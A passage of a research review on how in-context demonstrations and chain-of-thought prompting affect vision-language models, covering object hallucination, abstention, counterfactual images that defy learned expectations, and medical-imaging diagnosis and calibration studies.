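Demonstrations could make a model more reliable even if they teach it nothing new about pictures, for example by showing it when to decline. Shukor, Rame and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Task Performance*, investigated this with ten OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS models of 3 to 80 billion weights. They ran five tests with randomly chosen demonstrations and summarised the effects as follows:

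| Test | Effect of demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Inventing objects in captions | Worse with more than a few |
| Declining questions unrelated to the picture | Much better |
| Noticing small changes in a caption | Almost none |
| Explaining a given answer | Much better |
| Following detailed instructions | Slightly better |

This summary makes the finding on invented objects sound more uniform than it is. The next table gives CHAIRs, the share of captions with at least one invented object. The "zero-shot" prompts contained two examples without images, a convention from Flamingo. For IDEFICS, Shukor and colleagues also tried prompts with no examples.

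| Model (9B) | No examples | Two text-only examples | 4 shots | 8 shots | 32 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo v1 | – | 17.4% | 13.5% | 13.8% | 14.1% |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | – | 7.2% | 5.0% | 6.9% | 9.0% |
| IDEFICS | 5.0% | 31.4% | 9.4% | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| IDEFICS, instruction-tuned | 5.6% | 18.3% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Only OpenFlamingo v2 clearly invented more objects as the number of shots increased. Invented objects also rose as a share of all the objects it mentioned, from 4.2% at 4 shots to 6.7% at 32, so the increase was not only due to captions mentioning more objects. For IDEFICS, whether demonstrations increased the rate of invented objects depends on the baseline. The rate with 32 demonstrations was about twice the rate with no examples, but less than a third of the rate with two text-only examples. The instruction-tuned version invented fewer objects with demonstrations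 than under either baseline.

The text-only examples may have led the IDEFICS models to write captions that depended little on the new picture. CHAIR can't test this because it doesn't identify where an invented object came from. Checking whether the invented objects also appear in the examples would show how much of the problem is copying.

Shukor and colleagues had the models list the objects in the picture as well as write a caption, using demonstrations that included both. With 32 demonstrations, this lowered the rate for IDEFICS from 9.6% to 7.7% but raised it for OpenFlamingo v2 from 9.0% to 10.7%.

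### Abstention and explanations

Shukor and colleagues tested abstention with a set of questions, about 22% of which had nothing to do with the picture. The correct response to these was the keyword "doesnotapply". IDEFICS-9B's F1 score for recognising them rose from 26.9% with no examples in the prompt to 67.5% with 32.

Some of this gain must come from learning the keyword "doesnotapply". A prompt with four random demonstrations has a 37% chance of containing no unrelated question, and therefore no example of the keyword. With 32 demonstrations, that chance is almost zero. This may be why four demonstrations raised F1 only to 32.0%.

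However, the demonstrations made the model much better at telling when to write the keyword. The published scores imply that it abstained on about 22% of the unrelated questions with no demonstrations and 86% with 32, while its abstentions on ordinary questions, which it should have answered, rose from roughly 12% to 19%. The unrelated questions were easy to reject, and the test did not include relevant questions that can't be answered because the picture is blurred or incomplete.

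A two-step procedure helped when the first step used few demonstrations. The model first answered the question, then used 32 demonstrations to classify it as relevant or irrelevant to the picture. If the model classified the question as irrelevant, a program replaced the answer with the keyword. With four demonstrations in the first step, OpenFlamingo v2's F1 rose from 28.3% to 47.3%.

The improvement in explanations is harder to interpret because the score measured how closely the models' wording matched explanations written by people. IDEFICS-9B's score rose from 67.4 to 90.2, but the model could have learned the style of the explanations without understanding the pictures any better. The models also received the correct answer and had to justify it, so the test cannot show whether an explanation reflects how a model would have reached that answer.

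The caption test has a similar problem. When a false caption differed from the true one in a single object, attribute or relation, 32 demonstrations changed the 9-billion-parameter models' accuracy by only a few percentage points. IDEFICS-9B improved from 62.6% to 86.4% with false captions built from two altered parts, but those captions were often longer and clumsier than the true ones, so a model could learn to reject them by their style. All the models did poorly on another set of captions designed to remove such clues.

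There seem to be few tests from 2025 and 2026 of whether demonstrations reduce hallucination on POPE, CHAIR or similar measures. The 2023 results come from models whose language components had at most 65 billion parameters and were often frozen during training on images, so they are weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The closest recent evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who used altered pictures to test models' learned expectations.

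## Examples that correct a learned expectation

A vision-language model often answers "2" when asked how many legs a peacock has in a picture that shows it with three. If the prompt first shows other animals with their correct counts, such as a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, the model answers "3". Wang and colleagues at Princeton University used such cases to test whether demonstrations can correct a learned expectation. They often can in large open models, and the gains are mostly on altered pictures, where the expectation gives the wrong answer. Demonstrations help much less when a model is bad at the visual task itself.

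### Errors that survive a warning

Telling a model to look carefully does little to improve its accuracy. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered images of familiar subjects, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo. Five commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. Their accuracy on the altered ones averaged 17%, and 2% when they counted animals' legs. Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised the overall average by 1.9 percentage points, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it by 2.7.

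Sampling several answers did not expose these errors either. Over five runs, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their most common answer 93% of the time, but only 18% of their answers were right.

Newer models still often give the usual count when an image shows a different one. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of images that differ in a single count, such as a car with four wheels and the same car with six. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. In about 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning turned off, had the highest score on normal images (96.9%) but scored 47.5% on altered ones.

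A warning that some counts might be unrealistic raised the average score on altered images by 4.3 points, and thinking raised it by 3.8 points in the four open models tested. Models gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the images with a part removed, compared with 22–36% of those with a part added.

Showing the unaltered picture next to the altered one also helps only partly, according to *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026). On that benchmark, GPT-5 scored 78.3% on original images and 46.7% on altered ones. Unlike these prompts, demonstrations include solved cases in which the correct answer contradicts the expectation.

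### Real and altered images

Wang and colleagues chose five tasks with fixed sets of answers:

| Task | Example of an altered image | Real images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | A peacock with three legs | 90 | 110 |
| Naming an animal's colour | A pink raven | 120 | 120 |
| Naming a traffic sign's shape | A diamond-shaped stop sign | 120 | 120 |
| Naming the direction an object faces | An object turned to face up or down | 160 | 80 |
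| Naming one object's position relative to another | Two objects in an unusual arrangement | 160 | 80 |

The "real" images are the ones with ordinary content. Google's Gemini generated or redrew all the images, including the real ones, so the models could not tell the two groups apart by the marks that image generators leave. Each edit changed only the property in question. Two annotators then answered every question without knowing the intended answer, and an image was kept only if both gave that answer. This check removed 426 of 936 altered images, including almost two-thirds of the counting images.

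The models received 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations from the same task. The answers were balanced, and the demonstrations mixed real and altered images where possible. Each result with demonstrations is an average over ten different sets.

Accuracy should rise mainly on altered images if demonstrations correct expectations, but by similar amounts on real and altered images if they teach only the answer format. The direction task is a weaker test of this because the correct answers for its altered images (up and down) are never correct for its real images.

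### Two ways of answering

A model can find the number of legs by counting them or by recognising the animal and recalling the usual number. Wang and colleagues treat the model's answer as a weighted mixture of such methods, and demonstrations as evidence that shifts the weights. With only two methods, their formula becomes:

P(a | D, I, q) = w × P_image(a) + (1 − w) × P_expectation(a)

P_image(a) is the probability of answer a when the model answers from the image, and P_expectation(a) is the probability when it answers from its expectation. The weight w depends on the demonstrations D, the image I and the question q.

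Suppose the model counts a peacock's legs correctly 90% of the time when it answers from the image. When it answers from expectation, it says "2" 98% of the time and "3" 2% of the time. If demonstrations raise w from 0.2 to 0.7, the chances of a correct answer are:

| | Three-legged peacock | Two-legged peacock |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations (w = 0.2) | 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 19.6% | 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.98 = 96.4% |
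| With demonstrations (w = 0.7) | 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 63.6% | 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 92.4% |

The model gains 44 points on the altered bird. It loses 4 on the ordinary one because, for ordinary birds, the expectation is more accurate than counting. If the model counted correctly only half the time, the same shift would raise accuracy by 24 points on the altered bird and lower it by 24 on the ordinary one. Researchers cannot observe w directly, so the formula is an interpretation of the results, not a tested mechanism.

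### Gains on altered images

With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL-235B gained 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 on real ones. Qwen3-VL-32B gained 15.1 points on altered images and lost 1.6 on real ones. The gains on altered images depended on the size of the model:

| Task | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +11.0 | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 |
| Colour | +0.3 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 |
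| Shape | +2.3 | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 |
| Direction | +8.5 | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 |
| Position | +1.2 | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 |

Shuffling the answers in the demonstrations barely affected small models, but with 32 of these shuffled demonstrations, the largest model's accuracy on abstract drawings was 23.6 points lower than with no demonstrations.

The paper's figures for counting accuracy on real images are inconsistent. The two larger models' accuracy is reported to have fallen by 7.0 and 6.3 points, as the formula would predict for a model that counts badly. But Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 53.7% on all the counting images and from 4.2% to 35.8% on the altered ones. With 90 real and 110 altered images, its accuracy on the real ones must have risen from about 68% to 76%.

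The paper also gives two different gains for the same model on altered colour images, 15.3 and 26.7 points. The model gains more on altered images than on real ones in both versions, so that pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

Wang and colleagues report that five model families of about 30 billion weights all improved, by 9.7 to 30.3 points over all images. For three of the families, the scores on the separate tasks imply a much smaller gain:

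| Model | Reported overall gain | Gain implied by the task scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +9.7 | +10.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +11.5 | +11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +15.5 | +2.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | +18.3 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +30.3 | +19.6 |

If the task scores are right, demonstrations did little for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, which improved by only 1.0 and 0.6 points at counting legs.

Part of Qwen3.5's gain from examples probably did not come from correcting learned expectations. Its accuracy on the direction task rose from 28.3% to 72.8%, but it also rose from 15.0% to 99.9% on abstract drawings, which involve no familiar object. Guessing among the six directions would give 17%, so the examples probably clarified the task itself. The tasks on legs, colours and shapes give the clearest evidence that examples can correct expectations. Qwen3-VL-32B already scored at least 93.8% on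 the abstract versions of these tasks, so there was little about the tasks themselves for examples to clarify.

Accuracy also depends on which demonstrations are used. Qwen3-VL-32B averages 53.7% at counting legs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the ten sets. Some of that variation is randomness in the model's output, but a user who tries one set may see a much smaller or larger gain than the average.

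Demonstrations still helped when a misleading sentence, such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs", came before the question. The sentence lowered the model's accuracy to 28.9% without demonstrations and to 51.0% with 16. Adding thinking, limited to 1,024 tokens, to the demonstrations further improved only one of the four models tested, the smaller Gemma 4.

### Hiding the peacock

To find out which parts of the picture lead to the wrong answer, Wang and colleagues used probes that match each visual token's internal state to words. In the peacock picture, some tokens match "peacock", which supports the expected answer, and others match "leg", which supports the correct one. They classed any token that matched both as supporting the expected answer.

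With 16 demonstrations, all four models examined attended less to the "peacock" kind of token and more to the "leg" kind while answering. In Qwen3-VL-32B, average attention per token fell by 0.0029 for the "peacock" kind and rose by 0.0012 for the "leg" kind. These changes are large, since each of the image's 256 tokens would receive 0.0039 if attention were spread evenly over them.

To find out whether the "peacock" kind of token causes the errors, the researchers blocked the model from attending to those tokens while it wrote its answer. As a control, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The accuracies over real and altered images together were:

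| Model and task | No demonstrations | Random tokens hidden | Expectation tokens hidden | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, legs | 32.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, colour | 80.3% | 83.8% | 95.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, shape | 86.4% | 79.2% | 92.6% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, legs | 40.9% | 36.5% | 58.8% | 73.9% |

Without any demonstrations, hiding the tokens that identify the animal raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy at counting legs by 14.2 points. This is good evidence that recognising the animal causes some of the errors, and that the model can count better than its usual answers suggest. On real images, where the learned expectation is right, hiding the same kind of token lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 4.7 points.

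The results of two cruder experiments are consistent with this. Alzahrani and colleagues raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points by blurring everything except the parts to be counted. Vo and colleagues raised it by 21 points by removing the background.

It is less certain whether demonstrations work the same way. With 16 demonstrations in the prompt, hiding the "leg" tokens lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's counting accuracy from 54.4% to 24.3%, so the improved answers depend on that part of the picture. But hiding the legs would probably hurt any model that counts them. Hiding the same tokens without demonstrations in the prompt would show how much of the drop is specific to the demonstrations.

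### Testing whether a skill is present

Wang and colleagues propose using demonstrations as a diagnostic test. If a few examples correct an error, the model probably already had the visual skill, but a learned expectation was overriding that skill. If the examples do not correct the error, the skill may be weak, and the model may need different training.

Their counting results support the first half of this argument, because demonstrations did not seem to teach counting. Demonstrations helped less on altered animals with four or five legs than on those with fewer. The researchers also made 450 drawings with 8 to 16 simple shapes, which involve no expectation about animals. On these drawings, demonstrations raised accuracy for some counts and lowered it for others, including 10 and 15.

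The second half is weaker because demonstrations can also disrupt a skill a model already has. Qwen3.5-4B counted circles correctly 95.0% of the time without demonstrations and 23.3% with 16. A developer who saw only the 16-demonstration result would wrongly conclude that the model could not count.

Researchers can also test for a hidden skill by examining the model's internal state. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in a small LLaVA-OneVision model. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.3% accuracy, so the encoder's output evidently contained information about the extra leg. The full model was right 49.7% of the time and answered "4" for nearly every picture.

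But the classifier had learned from about 5,600 labelled images, so its success does not prove that the language model could use the same information. The full model was only 65.5% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, so its expectation about animals explains only part of the failure.

### Why these demonstrations did more than teach a format

On ordinary image questions, demonstrations had seemed to help mainly by showing models the answer format, and some small models captioned pictures just as well when the demonstration images were black. The images clearly matter in the Princeton experiment, where Qwen3-VL-32B did worse with blank demonstration images than with no demonstrations on all three tasks tested. With the blank images, it scored 28.4% at counting legs.

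One likely reason is the choice of task. The question is the same in every demonstration and the answers are balanced, so a model can't infer the next answer from the text alone. The errors also come from a learned expectation, which examples can contradict, while many errors on ordinary questions come from a missing fact or a misread detail. Model size matters too, since most of the earlier evidence came from models about as large as the ones that gained little here.

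Demonstrations from other tasks help to show what the model learns. With 16 of them, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy at counting legs was:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Counting animals' legs | 54.4% |
| Counting drawn shapes | 43.5% |
| Naming animals' colours | 34.6% |
| Naming traffic signs' shapes | 25.2% |
| Naming drawn shapes' colours | 20.2% |

Examples of counting drawn shapes produced half of the full gain, although the prompt contained no strange animals. Examples of animals in strange colours produced almost none of it. The model apparently benefits more from seeing the operation it has to perform than from learning that pictures may be odd, which fits the small effect of warnings. This comparison covers only one model and one task, so it is weak evidence about how well other skills transfer.

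### Commercial models

Wang and colleagues tested only open models. The closest evidence on commercial ones comes from Vo and colleagues, who gave two models from 2025 one demonstration with a four-legged animal and one with a five-legged animal:

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Two demonstrations | 25.3% | 1.8% |
| Two demonstrations, described as verified, and a hint that the animal is unusual | 60.8% | 8.3% |

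The reasoning model, o4-mini, sometimes wrote that the demonstrations must be mislabelled. With the hint, the share of its answers giving the usual number of legs fell from 97% to 13%. It had learned to avoid the expected answer without counting the legs, and it was still seldom right.

GPT-4.1's improvement is not clear evidence of counting either. About 75% of the test animals were five-legged mammals, so a model that copied "5" from the demonstration every time would have scored higher than GPT-4.1 did. Wang and colleagues think the earlier test used too few demonstrations, and too little variety in their answers, to show what models can do. Sixteen balanced demonstrations might work better on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, or those models might reject the labels, as o4-mini did.

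The Princeton tasks also accept only a number or a word from a short list, so they do not test whether demonstrations reduce invented details in a free description, where a model may rely on many expectations at once. A developer using the method would have to know which expectation is likely to mislead the model, then find or make pictures that contradict it.

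## Both methods on medical images

Asking a model to reason first usually lowers its accuracy on short questions about medical images. On harder cases that require diagnosis from several images, some commercial models gain five to seven points from reasoning first. In-context examples have greatly helped some models, but the models can also copy an answer from the prompt or overestimate how common a disease is. Most of these experiments measured only accuracy, and the main study of invented findings tested neither method.

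### Short questions

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, compared direct answering with chain-of-thought in seven models on five sets of medical questions. VQA-RAD and SLAKE use radiology images, PathVQA uses images of diseased tissue, PMC-VQA uses figures from medical papers, and OmniMedVQA covers many kinds of image. Reasoning lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset. The averages over the five datasets were:

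| Model | Direct | With reasoning | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 59.1% | −3.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2% | 58.2% | −5.0 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.4% | 61.9% | −8.5 |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.4% | 62.1% | −14.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 46.2% | −4.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58.4% | 57.0% | −1.4 |

The two models trained specifically for medicine lost the most. In the same comparison on five general tests, including ScienceQA and MathVista, Qwen3-VL did better with reasoning.

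Some of the loss may come from the answer format. The direct prompt specified "a single word or phrase", which suits questions with short free-text answers, while the reasoning prompt specified only a final answer in a box. Hulu-Med lost 23 to 24 points on PathVQA and SLAKE, which include such questions, but only 5 to 8 on PMC-VQA and OmniMedVQA, which are multiple-choice. Format can't explain all of the loss, though, because Lingshu's largest drop, 18.7 points, was on OmniMedVQA.

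Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast can reason without showing it, and Wu and colleagues do not say whether the models did so under the direct prompt. GPT-4o mini is not a reasoning model, so its drop in performance is better evidence of the effect of chain-of-thought, though the model is old.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *MME-CoT*, found a similar pattern in *M3CoTBench*, using 1,079 questions from 24 kinds of examination. A step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy in 15 of 18 models, by as much as 7.9 points for Lingshu-7B. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each lost less than half a point. But GPT-5 probably reasoned under both prompts, since it took only 10% longer with the step-by-step one, while the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B took 94 times as long. GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default, gained 1.3 points.

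The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 52.8% with the step-by-step prompt, 4.5 points higher than without it. The ordinary version scored 51.3% when it answered directly, so a user who switched from that to the reasoning version with the step-by-step prompt would gain only 1.5 points.

### Building on a misread cue

Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to errors in perception. Signs of disease are often subtle, and the model has to put them into words when it writes a rationale. If it describes a faint shadow as normal tissue, its later inferences and answer can build on that mistake.

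To test this, they blurred the OmniMedVQA images. Accuracy fell sharply with reasoning and more gradually without it. Accuracy also fell further with reasoning than without it when they removed the image or replaced it with a black one. They suggest that accuracy fell less without reasoning because the models were guessing from the question. But, as with the grey images in the spatial tests, a lower score could also mean that a model declined to answer.

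Jiang and colleagues describe a case that fits the account. A model treated two minor features of an eye, a narrow angle at the front and deposits on the iris, as the main evidence and wrongly concluded that the patient had angle-closure glaucoma. This mistake led it away from the correct treatment.

In other cases, the model reads the image correctly and goes wrong afterwards, so a sharper image would not fix the error. In one example from *MedProb* (2026), the model correctly described a lobed shape and a cartilage-like colour but based a false diagnosis on them. *MedProb* trained a simple classifier to read the answer to a medical question from a model's internal state. The classifier writes no rationale, so this kind of reasoning could not mislead it. With 50 labelled training examples, it exceeded 71% accuracy on all three models tested. As in Zhang's experiments with overlapping shapes,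 the correct information can be present while the model writes something false.

### Marked regions and expert descriptions

Wu and colleagues tried two remedies that need no retraining. One adds the coordinates of a box around the relevant part of the image to the prompt. The other adds a description of the image by a stronger medical model. They tested both on SLAKE, the only one of the five datasets that comes with boxes:

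| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Direct, both remedies | Reasoning, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91% | 66.16% | 84.35% | 84.45% |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.99% | 68.71% | 85.11% | 85.29% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.00% | 75.77% | 85.57% | 85.77% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.37% | 63.24% | 88.50% | 77.85% |

The two remedies together raised chain-of-thought scores by 10.0 to 18.3 points. As with the general repairs for chain-of-thought, the results are less impressive when compared with direct answering. When both methods had the remedies, chain-of-thought beat direct answering by only 0.1 or 0.2 points in three models, and it still trailed by almost 11 points in Hulu-Med.

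The remedies also require someone to find the relevant region first. Wrong boxes and descriptions severely lowered accuracy when models reasoned, so a mistake at this step could be worse than giving no help. Wu and colleagues suggest taking the information from existing clinical documents, but if it came from a radiologist's report, the model would partly be repeating the radiologist's findings.

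### Diagnosis from several images

Thinking has helped newer models with a harder task. In *Medical thinking with multiple images*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 720 teaching cases from Eurorad, a database run by the European Society of Radiology. Each case has a short clinical history, an average of eight images and five possible diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 57.2%. Thinking raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 49.9% to 54.9%, GPT-5-mini's from 33.2% to 39.7%, and GPT-5-nano's from 24.4% to 30.8%.

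GPT-5.2 answered 36 more of the 720 cases correctly. By McNemar's test, this gain is significant unless more than 337 cases switched between right and wrong. The result is consistent with the earlier gains on questions about several pictures.

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7.0 to 9.5 points when it wrote its own findings or a summary of the images and then answered from them. A summary written by the radiologists who contributed the case raised accuracy by 42 points, almost doubling it. Such a summary may come close to naming the diagnosis, so the 42-point gain probably overstates how much of the difficulty lies in reading the images.

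Two medical experts also checked 202 reasoning steps from 50 cases. They found errors in 44 steps, of which 34 involved misreading an image. This is better evidence of a perception problem than accuracy scores alone, but Yao and colleagues classified the errors by cause, not by how much they could harm a patient.

More reasoning does not always improve accuracy. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 50 difficult cases, each with one image and no list of options. It scored 25% at low and medium reasoning effort and 26% at high effort, while the average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds. The study did not include a condition without reasoning. Radiologists scored 83% and trainees 45%. According to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, an update from the same team, Gemini 3.0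 Pro later scored higher than the trainees, so GPT-5's scores no longer represent the best models.

### Similar cases as demonstrations

The best-known medical test of demonstrations, *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images* (Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues, 2024), dates from late 2023. In it, GPT-4V classified small images of tissue. The researchers either chose demonstrations at random or used Phikon, an encoder trained on cancer tissue, to retrieve images similar to the test image. They included the same number of examples for every diagnosis and put the most similar retrieved images first. Where the dataset identified patients, a program excluded images from the same patient as the test image.

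In one task, GPT-4V had to tell two kinds of bowel polyp apart, and in another it had to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes:

| Examples per diagnosis | Polyps, random | Polyps, similar | Lymph nodes, random | Lymph nodes, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7% | 56.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 63.3% | 65.8% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 71.7% | 69.4% | 81.7% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 83.4% | 75.0% | 88.3% |

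A 20-shot prompt contains ten examples for each of two diagnoses. Each test had only 60 images, so the advantage of similar over random examples in the last row is six to eight images. The gain over no examples is much larger. The polyp test was easier than clinical practice because it included only images on which all seven pathologists had agreed.

Ferber and colleagues also report that, without examples, GPT-4V recognised every lymph node image with a tumour but reported tumours in 80% of the healthy ones. With ten similar examples per diagnosis, it recognised 80% of the healthy images as healthy, and its overall score implies that it still found 29 of the 30 tumours.

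However, Phikon alone was ten points more accurate on the polyps than GPT-4V with demonstrations. Phikon classified each image by the most similar cases in the full labelled collection. GPT-4V could explain its answers in words, but a hospital that already had Phikon and the labelled images would not have needed GPT-4V for accuracy. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether reasoning helped.

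### Demonstrations written by experts

For *SMMILE*, Rabow, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 11 medical experts write 111 problems, each with at least two demonstrations designed to teach the task. They tested 15 models on free-text answers. They report that demonstrations raised scores by an average of 8 points when a language model judged the answers, though the scores they list for the 15 models imply 6.7. The average gain was 4.2 points when clinicians rated the answers.

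The two ratings for Qwen2.5-VL-72B with demonstrations were 42.6% and 31.5%. Rabow and colleagues suggest that the judge may accept answers that match the wording of the demonstrations but are clinically inadequate. Imitating the demonstrations had also inflated gains on ordinary image questions.

Seven of the 15 models scored below 27.9%, the score the judge gave to answers picked at random from the demonstrations. In a multiple-choice version with the demonstrations' answers as the options, demonstrations raised accuracy in three models and lowered it in 11. GPT-4o rose from 49.7% to 58.9%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 56.1% to 42.0%.

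Adding one irrelevant demonstration lowered the average score of nine open models from 24.9% to 22.7%. Adding one from the same medical specialty but about a different problem lowered it to 22.6%. The drops of 9.1% and 9.5% that Rabow and colleagues report are relative. The absolute losses are small, about two percentage points, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved in both cases. Still, a retrieval system that matches only the specialty could select unhelpful cases.

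The order of the examples had a much larger effect. Rabow and colleagues used 69 problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the new question. Accuracy was up to 71 points higher when such an example came last than when it came earlier. They describe this as a benefit of putting the most relevant example last, but a model that copied the last answer would produce the same result. Developers don't know the right answer in advance, so copying would be harmful in practice, and a model might diagnose cancer because the last example was a cancer case.

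### How common a disease looks in the prompt

The share of positive cases among the demonstrations can bias a diagnosis in a similar way. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on photographs of skin lesions and on X-rays that might show a collapsed lung. The models called new lesions malignant more often when the prompt contained more examples of malignant lesions.

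Balanced demonstrations did not remove all bias. Without demonstrations, GPT-4o predicted malignancy at nearly the same rate for light and dark skin. When the demonstrations had equal rates of malignancy in both groups, it predicted malignancy about 10 percentage points more often for dark skin. Its F1 score rose for patients with dark skin and fell for those with light skin, whichever skin tones the demonstrations showed. Gemini had a gap of about 20 points without demonstrations and a slightly smaller one with them. The size of these gaps is uncertain because the test set had only 104 images across the two groups, so 10 points is about five images.

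Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, attribute such gaps partly to demographic imbalance in the chosen demonstrations. They report that their selection method, which corrects for this imbalance, reduces differences by gender, race and ethnicity with little loss of accuracy.

### Invented findings and confidence

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions doesn't distinguish harmless errors from those that could lead to unnecessary surgery. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) therefore counted invented and missed findings in six models' answers about 856 chest X-rays. For X-rays with no abnormal findings, 54.0% of GPT-5.1's answers and 89.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's included an invented abnormality.

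These rates combine three prompts. One asks for a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that might explain the image. A program that matches words can count a condition listed only as a possibility as an invented finding. Differential diagnoses also had a higher error rate than yes-or-no questions, but the prompts ask for different things, so this difference is not evidence about chain-of-thought.

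A second model judged how serious the errors were and found at least one clinically dangerous error in 43.0% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers. But the main judge was also a Gemini model, and it was too strict. It reported a hallucination in 34 of the 38 answers in which people found none, so the rates of dangerous errors are probably overestimated.

The models' stated confidence was a poor warning of errors. In Wang and Li's test, Qwen2-VL gave 89% of its answers a confidence score of 100%, and 73.6% of those answers contained an error. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* reports a similar problem in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Given only the outlines of cell nuclei in breast tissue, their accuracy was 49.6%, but their average confidence was 67.6 out of 100. Neither study compared confidence with and without reasoning, although reasoning had made token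 probabilities less useful on general questions.

RadLE 2.0, the successor to the 50-case test, awards points for a confident right answer, deducts as many for a confident wrong one, and gives zero for "I don't know", according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On 200 cases, radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points and Claude Fable 5, the best of 16 models, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists but was not the top-scoring model. Open and specialised medical models attempted almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The test does not compare prompting methods, so it cannot show whether reasoning or demonstrations would improve these scores.

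### From test questions to patients

Most of these tests give the model a few selected images and a question with one right answer, and many also list the possible diagnoses. In practice, a radiologist may have to search hundreds of images from one scan, compare them with older scans, and report findings that nobody asked about. Eurorad's teaching cases are closer to this work because 30% of the test cases include follow-up scans, but a contributor has already selected the informative images.

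Diseases are also much more common in the tests than in many clinics. Half of Ferber and colleagues' lymph node images contained a tumour. If a system with GPT-4V's best error rates examined 1,000 images, 50 of them with tumours, it would correctly flag about 48 of those 50 but also wrongly flag 190 of the other 950, so about 80% of the images it flagged would have no tumour.

These experiments also tested models alone, so they did not measure whether doctors make better decisions with a model's help, or whether a fluent rationale makes a wrong diagnosis harder for them to reject.
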